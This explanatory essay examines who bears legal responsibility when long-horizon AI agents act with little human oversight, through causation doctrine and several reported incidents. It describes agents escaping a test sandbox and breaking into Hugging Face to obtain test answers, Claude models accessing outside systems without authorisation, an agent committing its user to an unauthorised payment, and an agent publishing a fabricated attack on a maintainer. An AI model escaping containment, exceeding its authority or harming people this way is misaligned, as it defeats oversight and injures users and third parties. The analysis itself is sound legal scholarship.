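# Who is responsible for what long-horizon AI agents do when humans have little input?

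## What are long-horizon AI agents, and what does responsibility for their acts mean?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, running programs, sending messages, filling in forms or spending money. A long-horizon agent does this over many steps, for hours or longer, and decides for itself how to reach the goal. Almost all such agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in response to what it is given. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and individuals use them to answer messages and book travel.

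A person typically gives the agent a goal in a sentence or two and comes back later to see what it has done, which is most of the appeal. But because the agent picks its own steps, it sometimes does damage through a step that no human chose or looked at, and then it is unclear who should answer for it. The person who set the task didn't know about the step, and the company that trained the model didn't know about the task at all. The same question arises when an unplanned step turns out to be worth money, though people argue about it less.

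### How an agent works

An ordinary chatbot produces a reply, and a person decides what to do with it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on how accident law should treat agents, contrasts two requests. Someone who asks for a draft email reads it and decides whether to send it. But if someone asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to next week's conference, the agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the card details and buy the ticket before anyone has checked any of these steps.

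An agent gets from the request to the ticket by running a loop. Ordinary software called a harness gives the model the goal, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model writes text that breaks the goal into subgoals (find fares, check the dates, pay), then writes a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names a tool and the details to give it. The model cannot buy or delete anything by itself. The harness reads the tool call, carries it out, and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. If the result shows that the fare has sold out or the website has returned an error, the model may revise the subgoal or replace it. The loop runs until the model reports that it has met the goal, the time or money runs out, or a person stops it.

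A language model keeps nothing from one of these rounds to the next except what the harness feeds back to it. Agents that run for days therefore need memory, usually files of notes, plans and past results that the harness reloads. When the record grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness commonly has the model summarize the older part, and the summary can leave out a limit the user mentioned on the first day. Some agents also start work without a new request. OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent on one's own computer, restarts its agent on a schedule, keeps its memory between sessions and lets it send messages on the user's behalf through WhatsApp, Slack and similar services.

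An agent can also hand parts of the job to sub-agents, which are copies of the same model or other models, with their own instructions and tools. The sub-agents send their results back to the first agent, and the person who set the goal often sees only the final report. The rest is kept only in the interaction log, which records instructions, agent steps, tool calls and approvals. Yao would make this log the main evidence in court, because a judge can use it to look for the point where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised. The log is better evidence of what happened than of why, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced the action.

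The best-documented case of agents completing a long task without human help is an alarming one. In July 2026 a group of agents escaped from a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents took under 13 hours to get from running code on a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. No human took any of the steps. The incident shows that a long task no longer necessarily requires human involvement. But it is a single measure from one kind of work, with the usual safeguards off and many failed attempts along the way, so we can infer little from it about how often an agent left alone with a company's accounts will get them right.

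### The people involved, and how much they decide

Several parties are involved in building and using an agent. The developer trains the underlying model. The integrator turns the model into an agent by adding tools, memory and permissions, which determine, for instance, whether the agent can make a payment without asking first. The operator, called the "deployer" in many laws, is the person or company that runs the agent for their own purposes. The user gives the agent its task. At home the user is usually also the operator, while at work the user is often an employee of the operator. Many firms also name a reviewer, who is assigned to check what the agent has done or approve certain steps but may not actually do so.

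One company can fill all of these roles, or they can be split among five parties who have never met. When they are split, no single party has all the relevant knowledge and control. The developer knows how the model tends to go wrong but doesn't know the job it will be given. The operator knows the job but knows the model mainly from the developer's description. The integrator decides what the agent can access, generally long before anyone has thought of the specific task.

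How much humans decide also varies. Sometimes a person sets both the goal and the means, like an engineer who directs a coding assistant file by file and reads every change. Yao calls this pure tool use and leaves it to existing rules on defective products and missing warnings.

More often the person sets only the goal. Yao describes this as the human controlling the "what" and the agent the "how". But a goal comes with unstated limits. Someone who asks for a speaking slot at a conference is content for the agent to send some emails and might accept a modest fee, but has certainly not agreed to spend a year's savings, even though the request doesn't rule it out. Yao concedes that such spending could be described as either authorised or unauthorised. His test is whether the costly step was part of a plan the person had shared in, or a route the agent chose without consulting them.

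In other runs, the agent sets the goal as well as the means. It replaces its subgoals or takes up an aim that nobody gave it, and does not check back. Yao calls this autonomous drift. His main example is a scenario based on lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies. In it, a companion chatbot moves towards encouraging self-harm over long conversations with a vulnerable user, though nobody directed it to.

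The line between setting the means and setting the goal depends on how broadly one describes the goal. If an agent steals the answers to a test, one can say that it kept the goal it was given, a high score, and chose a bad way to reach it. One can equally say that the goal was to attempt the questions honestly and that the agent replaced it with another. The log can't be used to determine which description is right. Yao reduces the problem by applying his categories to stages of an interaction, so that one incident can begin as delegation and end as drift, but someone still has to decide where the change occurred.

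"Minimal human input" describes runs in which a person sets a general goal or gives a formal approval, but neither chooses nor examines the steps that lead to the outcome. The approval can make a run look closely supervised when it was not. In a related case, *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The AI system supplied the content, but the lawyers filed the brief, and it was their job to check it before filing it. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on an unread summary is in a similar position.

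### What "responsible" can mean

People use the word for at least five different things, and arguments about agents often slide from one to another.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. It means only having brought the outcome about, so a storm can be responsible for a flood. Blame is a moral judgement that someone acted badly, and it normally requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Philosophers worry that AI agents could cause harms that seem to call for blame when nobody meets those conditions, a problem they call a responsibility gap. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to suffer a penalty. It can exist without blame, as when a careful employer has to pay because its driver hit a parked car.

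Responsibility can also mean a duty to explain and repair, which involves finding out what went wrong, telling the people affected and putting it right. A company can accept this duty without admitting fault. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so after some of them broke into outside systems during tests. It wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that many factors had contributed but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this approach to the blameless post-mortem, a review in which engineers look for causes without assigning blame. A court could not treat Anthropic's statement as settling who pays.

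Credit is the favourable counterpart of all this: praise, payment or ownership for a good result.

These kinds of responsibility can fall on different people in a single run. Suppose an employee of a mail-order bookseller asks an agent to tidy the order database over a weekend. The agent merges what look like duplicate orders, and 400 customers never get their books. In the same run, it finds that a courier has been overcharging the firm by $60,000 a year. The employee's request, the agent's merging, and a default setting that let the agent delete records without a backup all helped cause the lost orders. If a manager at the integrator had read a dozen complaints about that setting and left it alone, most of the blame belongs to that manager and hardly any to the employee. But the customers have a contract with the bookseller, which owes them their books or their money regardless of who was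 at fault. Whoever at the firm holds the log and can rebuild the orders has to explain what happened and repair it. The employee will probably be thanked for the discovery of the overcharge, despite not having asked about couriers and although nobody was looking for it.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face told its users that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not know which model was used in the attack or who was running it, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in during an internal test.

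In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous activity in its products and reduced their tendency to refuse such work. For safety, it relied on an isolated computing environment with no direct access to the internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and tried to get them. OpenAI called these actions an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the exercises. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

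The dates matter for any later argument about fault, because the breach was not the first sign of trouble. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to an ExploitGym run; the on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
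| 4–6 July | Agent activity knocks out an internal service; staff find that agents had gained administrator control of it, and close the weaknesses they know of |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test, link its agents to the intrusion and inform Hugging Face |
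| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. So although no human chose to attack Hugging Face, people did choose to let the 27 June run continue and to restart the tests on 7 July. In OpenAI's defence, its staff had by then fixed the problems they had found, and the agents used something else.

Accounts of the attack's length differ depending on what they include. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reprints the summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The average was one action every 22 seconds. The count includes what the agents did in other parties' systems on the way to Hugging Face. The break-in at Hugging Face itself began on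 11 July.

The two companies' accounts of the damage are consistent. OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test, and it found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Schneier, a security specialist, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under American computer-crime law.

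Hugging Face referred to "an autonomous AI agent system", in the singular. OpenAI's report describes many agents in separate test runs, which left notes for one another on an improvised message board so that one run could use what another had found. If that is right, there may have been no single agent that planned the whole attack.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has disclosed incidents involving its models. On 30 July it reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models, wrongly told that they had no internet access, gained unauthorised entry to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder conduct with what the company called minimal real-world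 impact, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies.

### The Davos sponsorship

The second case, which Yao takes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026, is smaller and more personal. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a yearly gathering of politicians and executives. Then he went to bed. Overnight the agent wrote to people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

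Heyneman was both user and operator. He had authorised the search for a way in but, in Yao's reading, not a major payment. No money moved overnight, but the agent made a promise in his name. The businessman who thought he had a sponsor therefore also had something to lose. Responsibility depends heavily on what the businessman knew, or could have guessed, about who was writing to him.

### The attack on a software maintainer

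In February 2026, a coding agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that has around 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The project requires a human behind any new code who can show that they understand it. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then looked through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him, and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, with invented details presented as fact. The agent later posted an apology and continued submitting code to other projects.

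The operator came forward anonymously some days later, and Shambaugh quotes their account at length in a follow-up post. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. It ran on OpenClaw, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing. The operator supervised it with messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and told the agent to "act more professional" after complaints came in. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

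OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file, and this agent's file included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to "stand down". The agent also had permission to rewrite the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines were added. The attack looks like the result of a careless instruction if the operator wrote those lines, but it is closer to drift if the agent did.

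All of this relies on the account of someone nobody can identify. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI throughout. There is decent evidence that the agent acted on its own, since it was active continuously for 59 hours around the incident and wrote long, researched posts faster than a person could have. That possibility makes the case hard, because in the other two a human intended the attack.

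### The spoiled medicines

The last case is invented so that it can include a reviewer and a large loss. A distributor stores medicines for its customers. It runs an agent that an integrator built on another company's model, and a manager at the distributor tells the agent to cut storage costs over 90 days. For two months, the agent saves money by steps such as renegotiating a cleaning contract and moving stock out of half-empty rooms. Nobody examines these steps or objects to them.

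On day 61, the agent switches off the temperature alerts in a cold store to save money. The store later grows too warm, nobody is warned, and a customer's medicines worth $1 million spoil. The manager never mentioned alerts, and nobody thought to forbid changing them. The distributor had named a reviewer, who received a daily summary of the agent's work and had the power to stop the agent, but by day 61 the reviewer was only skimming the summaries. This example leaves open whether that day's summary mentioned the alerts, because the answer may change how we judge the reviewer and whoever designed the summaries.

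## Does an agent's own choice break the link between a human act and the harm?

When the agent in the medicine case switched off the temperature alerts, the manager's request was two months old and had nothing to do with alerts. If the customer sues over the spoiled stock, the distributor, the integrator and the developer can each argue that the agent's choice, not their own conduct, caused the loss. Courts often hear this kind of argument, because a careless act often causes harm only through someone else's later decision. Judges first ask whether the defendant's conduct was a cause of the harm at all. If it was, they ask how far liability should reach, since any act has endless consequences and nobody could pay for all of them. American lawyers call this limit proximate cause or scope of liability, and English lawyers discuss it under legal causation and remoteness.

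### But-for cause

An act is a but-for cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Almost everyone connected with an agent has done something that meets this test. If the manager had not asked for savings, the agent would never have touched the cold store. It also could not have done so if the developer had not trained the model, or if the integrator had not given the agent access to the building's controls.

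Some people who behaved badly escape liability under this test. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case that Wiss-Carline (2026) summarises, three night-watchmen went to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea with arsenic in it, and the casualty officer sent them home without examining them. One of the men died. His widow lost her negligence claim because even proper treatment would not have saved him. The reviewer in the medicine case could be in the same position as the casualty officer if the summary for day 61 left out the alerts, because reading it properly would have made no difference. The customer would then do better to pursue whoever designed the summaries. But if the summary mentioned the alerts, someone who read it properly could have turned them back on, so the skimming helped cause the loss.

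Agents' persistence makes the test harder to apply. In early July, OpenAI's staff closed the weaknesses they knew of, but agents then got out through a different one. If Hugging Face complained that OpenAI had left a particular weakness open, OpenAI could answer that agents this persistent would have found another. That answer fails if the complaint is that OpenAI should not have restarted the tests on 7 July, because without the tests no agents would have been looking for weaknesses.

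Engineers may be able to test what an agent would have done under a different instruction, whereas nobody could rerun the night-watchman's visit to the hospital with a doctor examining him. If the model is still available and the interaction log is complete, they could restore the agent to roughly its state on day 60, change one instruction, and run it a few hundred times to see how often it still switches off the alerts. A civil court needs to know only what would probably have happened, so this frequency is about the right sort of evidence. It would be less convincing where other people were reacting to the agent at the time, as the Swiss businessman was in the Davos case.

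### Why a free human act usually breaks the chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), asked what judges and ordinary people mean when they pick one cause out of many. They found that people trace a harm back through natural events but tend to stop at a free and deliberate human act. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. As the flames are about to die out, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The cigarette was a but-for cause, but most people would say the man with the petrol caused the forest fire. Lawyers call an act like his a superseding cause or, in England, a *novus actus interveniens*.

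The leading English decision is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note in *The Journal of Criminal Law*, recounts that Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction and held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a "fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug. Lord Bingham explained that the criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as able to make their own decisions. He quoted the scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging someone to do something, or telling them they will benefit, may make it much more likely but does not cause it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil.

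A murder case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2026 concerned how much a person must know to count as informed. The prosecution alleged that Benjamin Field gave Peter Farquhar strong whisky, secretly intending that it should kill him. Farquhar died, and he also had a prescribed sedative in his body. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal quashed the murder conviction because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and Field's hidden intention did not change what the drink was. The judges accepted that the case would have been different if Farquhar had been given a sedative in secret, since it would have made the whisky more dangerous than he knew. Scottish Legal News reported in December that the Supreme Court had unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal and held that *Kennedy* remained good law.

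This rule fits agents best where a person, not the agent, makes the last decision. Suppose the operator of MJ Rathbun did order the attack on Shambaugh. The companies whose models wrote the post would then be in roughly Kennedy's position, because they supplied something that an informed adult chose to misuse. If nobody ordered the attack, no informed adult's choice separates what the companies did from the harm. Oddly, a model's developer may therefore be better protected when the human involved was malicious than when the human was merely inattentive. A reviewer's approval gives less protection, because someone who approves a summary that omits the alerts has not made an informed decision to do without them.

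### When guarding against the act was the point

In *Kennedy*, a criminal case, Lord Bingham warned that causation does not work the same way in every branch of law. Civil courts quite often hold a defendant liable for what another person freely chose to do, if the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders in state custody were working on an island in Poole Harbour under three officers. Seven offenders escaped, took one yacht and damaged another. The yacht company alleged that the officers had gone to bed and left the offenders unsupervised. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, even though the offenders had chosen to escape and nobody had told them to take a boat. Lord Reid thought that a defendant could be liable for harm resulting from another person's act only if that act had been at least very likely. Taking a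 boat was very likely here because it was the obvious way off the island.

*Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999) went further. Police officers put a man they knew was a suicide risk in a cell and left a flap in the door open, and he used it to hang himself. He was of sound mind, so his act was as free as the heroin user's in *Kennedy*. The House of Lords still held the police liable, because a duty to prevent a prisoner's suicide would be meaningless if the suicide itself ended that duty. The judges halved the damages to reflect his share of the responsibility.

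New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980). A contractor had dug up a street without putting a proper barrier between the excavation and the traffic. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove into the site. His car hit a worker, and boiling enamel splashed over him and set him alight. The contractor blamed the driver. The court replied that leaving out the barrier was negligent because a careless driver might enter the site, and that the contractor could be liable without foreseeing exactly how the accident would happen.

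These cases matter more for agents than *Kennedy* does. A company isolates a test environment to keep an agent off the internet, and it requires approval for payments to keep an agent from spending too much. If the company sets up either precaution carelessly and the agent gets onto the internet or overspends, the agent has done what the precaution was meant to prevent.

### The American tests

Most American judges consult the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the case law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, drafts and revises it. The Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. The Restatement (Second) of 1965 and the relevant volume of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, treat intervening acts rather differently.

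Section 442 of the 1965 text lists six considerations for deciding whether an intervening force supersedes the defendant's negligence: whether it brought about a different kind of harm from the one the negligence threatened, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, whether it operated independently of the situation the defendant created, whether it came from a third person's act or failure to act, whether that act was wrongful, and how culpable it was. An agent is not a person in law, so the last three do not obviously apply. The first three favour the customer in the medicine case. Spoiled stock is the harm that working alerts prevent, and the agent was doing its assigned job when it turned them off, though the distributor could argue that turning them off was extraordinary.

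The sections that follow turn the list into rules:

| Section (1965) | Rule in plain words | If courts applied it to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 442A | A force whose intervention the defendant foreseeably made likelier does not supersede | Favours the victim where the integrator gave broad permissions |
| 442B | If the harm is the kind the negligence risked, the route to it does not matter, except where a third person caused it on purpose and that lay outside the risk | Favours the victim, unless the agent counts as a person acting on purpose |
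| 443 | A normal consequence of the situation the defendant created does not supersede | Turns on what is normal for agents |
| 447 | A third person's negligence does not supersede if the defendant should have expected it or it was not highly extraordinary | Covers the agent that misses the importance of the alerts |
| 448 | A third person's deliberate wrong or crime does supersede, unless the defendant should have realised it was likely | Could help a defendant whose agent broke into a computer system |
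| 449 | If the likelihood of the act is what made the defendant negligent, the act never ends liability, even if it was criminal | Defeats that defence where the defendant's job was to contain the agent |

OpenAI might invoke section 448 over the Hugging Face breach, because a person who did what the agents did would probably have committed a crime. But OpenAI had isolated the tests because agents trained to exploit software might exploit something outside the tests. If a court found the isolation careless, section 449 would apply and the agents' choice would not be a defence.

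The 2010 text replaces most of this with a single idea, the risk standard. Under section 29, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. The commentary imagines a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe. Handing it over was careless because she might shoot someone, not because she might drop it, so the hunter is not liable for the injured toe. Section 34 applies the same standard where an independent act or a force of nature also helped to cause the harm. A court that follows it need not decide which of the two an AI agent's choice is more like, because the same standard applies to both.

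### What an agent most resembles

Courts that keep to the older rules do have to decide, or at least to reason by comparison.

An agent looks most like a free adult, because it weighs options, gives reasons and often knows more about the facts than the person who set the task. But Hart and Honoré's rule assumes that the first actor did little to shape the second actor's aims. An agent's developer shaped its tendencies in training, its integrator gave it tools, and its operator gave it a goal. Kennedy, by contrast, had not trained the other man to want heroin. When a court decides that a free adult's choice breaks the link, the victim or the prosecutor can still pursue that adult. If an agent's choice broke the link, the victim would have a claim against a program that owns nothing.

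The law's exceptions for the young offer a closer comparison. An adult who sends a small child to steal is guilty of the theft, although the child picked up the goods. An adult who leaves matches within a child's reach isn't excused because the child chose to strike one. An agent that turns off alerts without grasping why they matter acts a little like that child. But an agent's mistakes are harder to predict. Every juror knows roughly what a six-year-old will do with matches, while an agent may write software as well as a professional and, in the same hour, ignore a limit that any trainee would understand.

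Comparing an agent to an animal is useful because it makes the agent's history matter. In many American states, a dog's owner is in a worse legal position if the dog has bitten before. A court taking that approach would look closely at the forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May and the alert they traced in June. However, a developer can change an agent's behaviour overnight, far faster than a dog's habits change, so the record of last month's model may prove little about this month's.

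Ordinary wind and rain do not break the chain of causation, while a freak storm may. The comparison with natural forces suits an agent that makes a random slip but fits poorly when an agent is pursuing a goal. Such an agent may try one barrier after another, which makes a small gap far more dangerous than it would be against a force with no aim. In that respect, the nearest match may be the young offenders on the island, who wanted to get off it and were in the charge of people who knew they might try. This comparison also draws attention to what the people in charge knew and could have done.

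### The argument from unpredictability

Defendants will still argue that people cannot guard against what nobody can predict. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reviews several scholars who think this is a serious obstacle for victims. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that even when a human has mishandled an AI system, the system's unforeseeable actions often break the link between that mistake and the harm. Mark Chinen argues that a system that changes by itself breaks the link between any human decision and the result. The objection has some merit, because a developer cannot test a model in every situation where customers will use it, and a rule that makes people liable for harms they could not foresee gives them no guidance about which precautions to take.

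One reply is that unpredictability was itself the known risk. People buy agents because agents find steps that their users would not have thought of. A company that advertises this can hardly claim to be surprised when one of those steps causes harm. Software had also gone beyond its author's intentions long before AI agents, as the worm that Robert Morris released in 1988 did.

The reply is a good one, but it isn't always enough for the victim to win. Knowing that an agent will do something unexpected is different from knowing that it will do a particular kind of damage. A distributor might expect its agent to choose an odd supplier and have no reason to expect it to interfere with refrigeration. The reply also assumes that somebody was careless. If using the agent was reasonable despite its unpredictability, a negligence claim fails before the question of superseding causes arises, and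 the victim needs some form of liability without fault. If using it was unreasonable because of what it might do, the defendant can't call that same behavior unforeseeable when it happens. So the argument from unpredictability can succeed only where someone was careless about one danger and the agent brought about another.

### How much detail to put in the description

Whether the agent brought about "another" danger depends on how one describes what happened, and lawyers can describe the same loss at almost any level of detail. In the medicine case, foreseeability disappears as the description gets longer:

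| Level of detail | What happened | Who might have expected it |
|---|---|---|
| General | An agent told to cut costs took a step that damaged stored goods | Anyone who had thought about the matter, including the manager |
| Intermediate | The agent turned off a safeguard to save money, and the goods it protected spoiled | An integrator or developer who had seen agents drop safeguards to meet a target, and probably a distributor that had listed what the agent could change |
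| Specific | On day 61, after renegotiating a cleaning contract and emptying several rooms, the agent turned off the alerts in one cold store, which grew too warm while the reviewer was skimming | Nobody |

All three descriptions are true. The customer's lawyer will naturally use the general one and the defendants' lawyers the specific one.

Courts have not found a formula for choosing how broadly to describe the harm that had to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him. The House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that the explosion was only an unusual way of causing them. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, an asbestos cover slid into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted a minute or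 two afterwards and burned a man nearby. The Court of Appeal thought that a splash might have been foreseeable but a chemical eruption was not, so the man lost. One could easily describe both accidents as burns from a known source of heat. The decisions can be reconciled with some effort, but the second would have been hard to predict from the first.

The risk standard does better because it ties the description to the particular act that was careless. If the integrator's mistake was to let the agent change safety settings without asking anyone, the danger was that the agent might turn off a safeguard and something it protected might come to harm. This is the intermediate description, which nobody chose to help either side, and the spoiled medicines fit it. If the only mistake was to give the agent a card with too high a spending limit, the danger was overspending, which does not cover the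 spoiled medicines.

The customer's lawyer still has some freedom to choose which mistake to complain of. The risk is narrow if the mistake is described as "letting the agent change the alerts", but very wide if it is described as "letting an unpredictable agent loose in a warehouse". The commentary to the 2010 Restatement accepts that some cases have more than one plausible description and leaves them to the common sense of the jury. That doesn't much help a company predict what it might have to pay for.

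### Abungu's proposal

Abungu would fix a general description by rule, but only for one part of the case. An American claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the injury both in fact and proximately. Foreseeability may come up under duty, breach and proximate cause. The judge decides whether there was a duty, while the jury normally decides the rest. A developer may therefore end the case before a jury hears it by persuading the judge that nobody could have foreseen its agent's exact mistake.

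How likely this is depends on the state. Oregon courts in effect presume a duty. Iowa and Nebraska presume one unless there are strong policy reasons against it. New York courts, as Abungu describes them, examine the facts of each case, which gives the developer its best chance of avoiding a duty. Abungu would leave Oregon's approach alone and allow policy exceptions elsewhere only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. Abungu would have courts that examine the facts of each case accept as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" of an agent the defendant developed. (Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.) The rules on breach and proximate cause would stay the same.

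Abungu illustrates the change with a hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. At present, the developer might argue that no reasonable developer could have anticipated the unusual interaction between the agent's planning and this hospital's data that caused the mistake. A judge in a state where courts decide duty on the particular facts might agree. Under the proposal, the judge would ask only whether there was a personal injury and whether it came from misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The family would establish that the developer owed a duty, but would still have to show that the developer had been careless and that the death was closely enough connected to that carelessness.

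The moral case for the proposal rests on what Abungu calls abstraction choices. An engineer who designs a coffee machine decides that the source of the water is someone else's concern. Abungu argues that developers similarly choose complex models and training methods that reward results without specifying each step, and accept opacity and unpredictability in exchange for better performance. They shouldn't then be able to use the unpredictability as a defence. This is a persuasive reason not to feel sorry for developers, but it is weaker as an account of their options. The more transparent alternatives Abungu lists include decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow neural networks, none of which could run a warehouse from a one-sentence request. In practice, the choice is often whether to build such an agent at all. If building one is acceptable, it is hard to see how the choice to build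 it can also be the fault, and the argument starts to look like one for liability without fault.

Such a general description makes nearly everything foreseeable at the duty stage. Suppose the hospital's agent mistakenly moves a patient's operation from Monday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday a lorry hits the patient's car on the way there. The injury would not have happened without the malfunction, so on a literal reading it falls within Abungu's category. But nobody thinks the developer should pay. Under the risk standard, this is because the roads are no more dangerous on a Tuesday, and the risk of a road accident isn't what makes it careless to get the date wrong. The claim would fail on proximate cause, as Abungu intends.

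So the proposal does not make developers liable for everything, but it leaves the level of description unsettled and moves that dispute from the judge to the jury. The developer's lawyer can give the jury the same long account of unusual data and unexpected planning. Abungu thinks that juries handle such arguments fairly and that the real obstacle to victims is the earlier decision about duty. The evidence for this is thin. Abungu notes that a claim can fail if the harm came through an unexpected chain of events, and cites a case in which a runaway engine went round a circular track and hit a passenger, but the court held that injury to be foreseeable. The decision is encouraging for victims, but it doesn't show how a modern jury would decide a case about an agent.

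Abungu's paper is also narrower than its title suggests. It deals with personal injury claims against developers and leaves out purely economic loss. The Hugging Face breach, the Davos sponsorship and the spoiled medicines involved no personal injury. Shambaugh's complaint is mainly about his reputation, although Abungu counts harm to mental well-being as injury. The proposal would cover the medicine case if a patient had taken one of the spoiled doses, but as it stands, it would not help the customer who lost $1 million.

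### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has removed one version of the defence by statute. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code applies when someone sues over harm that they blame on an AI system. A defendant who built, adapted or used the system may not argue in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The section seems to cover developers, integrators, operators and users. It is not limited to personal injury, and its definition of artificial intelligence includes much simpler systems than agents.

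The section began as Assembly Bill 316, which the governor approved in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Trade unions supported the bill, while the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The version introduced in January 2025 covered only those who had developed or used the AI, so a company that adapted someone else's model might have argued that it had done neither. Amendments in September clarified which defences and evidence would still be allowed, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the final law "narrow but targeted".

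Under the section, a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability, and show that another person or company was partly at fault. The section also creates no new liability, so the claimant must still prove whatever the claim ordinarily requires, which in negligence includes a lack of reasonable care.

The difficult word in the section is "other". In California, a third person's superseding act is an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise and prove. The section clearly stops a defendant from treating the agent as that third person. It is less clear what happens when a defendant argues that it could not reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm because the agent did something no agent had done before. The section allows evidence about foreseeability, but this argument is close to saying that the agent acted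 by itself. Courts could decide by looking at the purpose of the evidence. They could admit evidence of what the company knew, tested and could have expected, while rejecting any argument that the company should escape liability because the agent made the last decision.

On that reading, the section rules out comparing an agent to a free adult but does not solve the problem of description. If the medicine case came to a California court, the integrator could not defend itself by saying the agent chose to turn off the alerts. But it could still call an engineer to testify that no agent of this type had ever interfered with a safety control in two years of use. It could also show that the distributor's reviewer had stopped reading the summaries properly, and ask the jury to make the distributor bear part of the loss.

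## When is a person or company bound by what its AI agent does?

Under the law of agency, one person, the principal, may have to answer for what another does on their behalf, even if the principal did nothing wrong. Lawyers use this law to deal with two problems that the rules on causation leave unsolved. Those rules can stop a careless company from avoiding liability by blaming its agent's choices, but they don't help a victim who cannot show that anyone was careless. They also don't settle whether Heyneman owed 24,000 francs for a sponsorship agreed while he slept.

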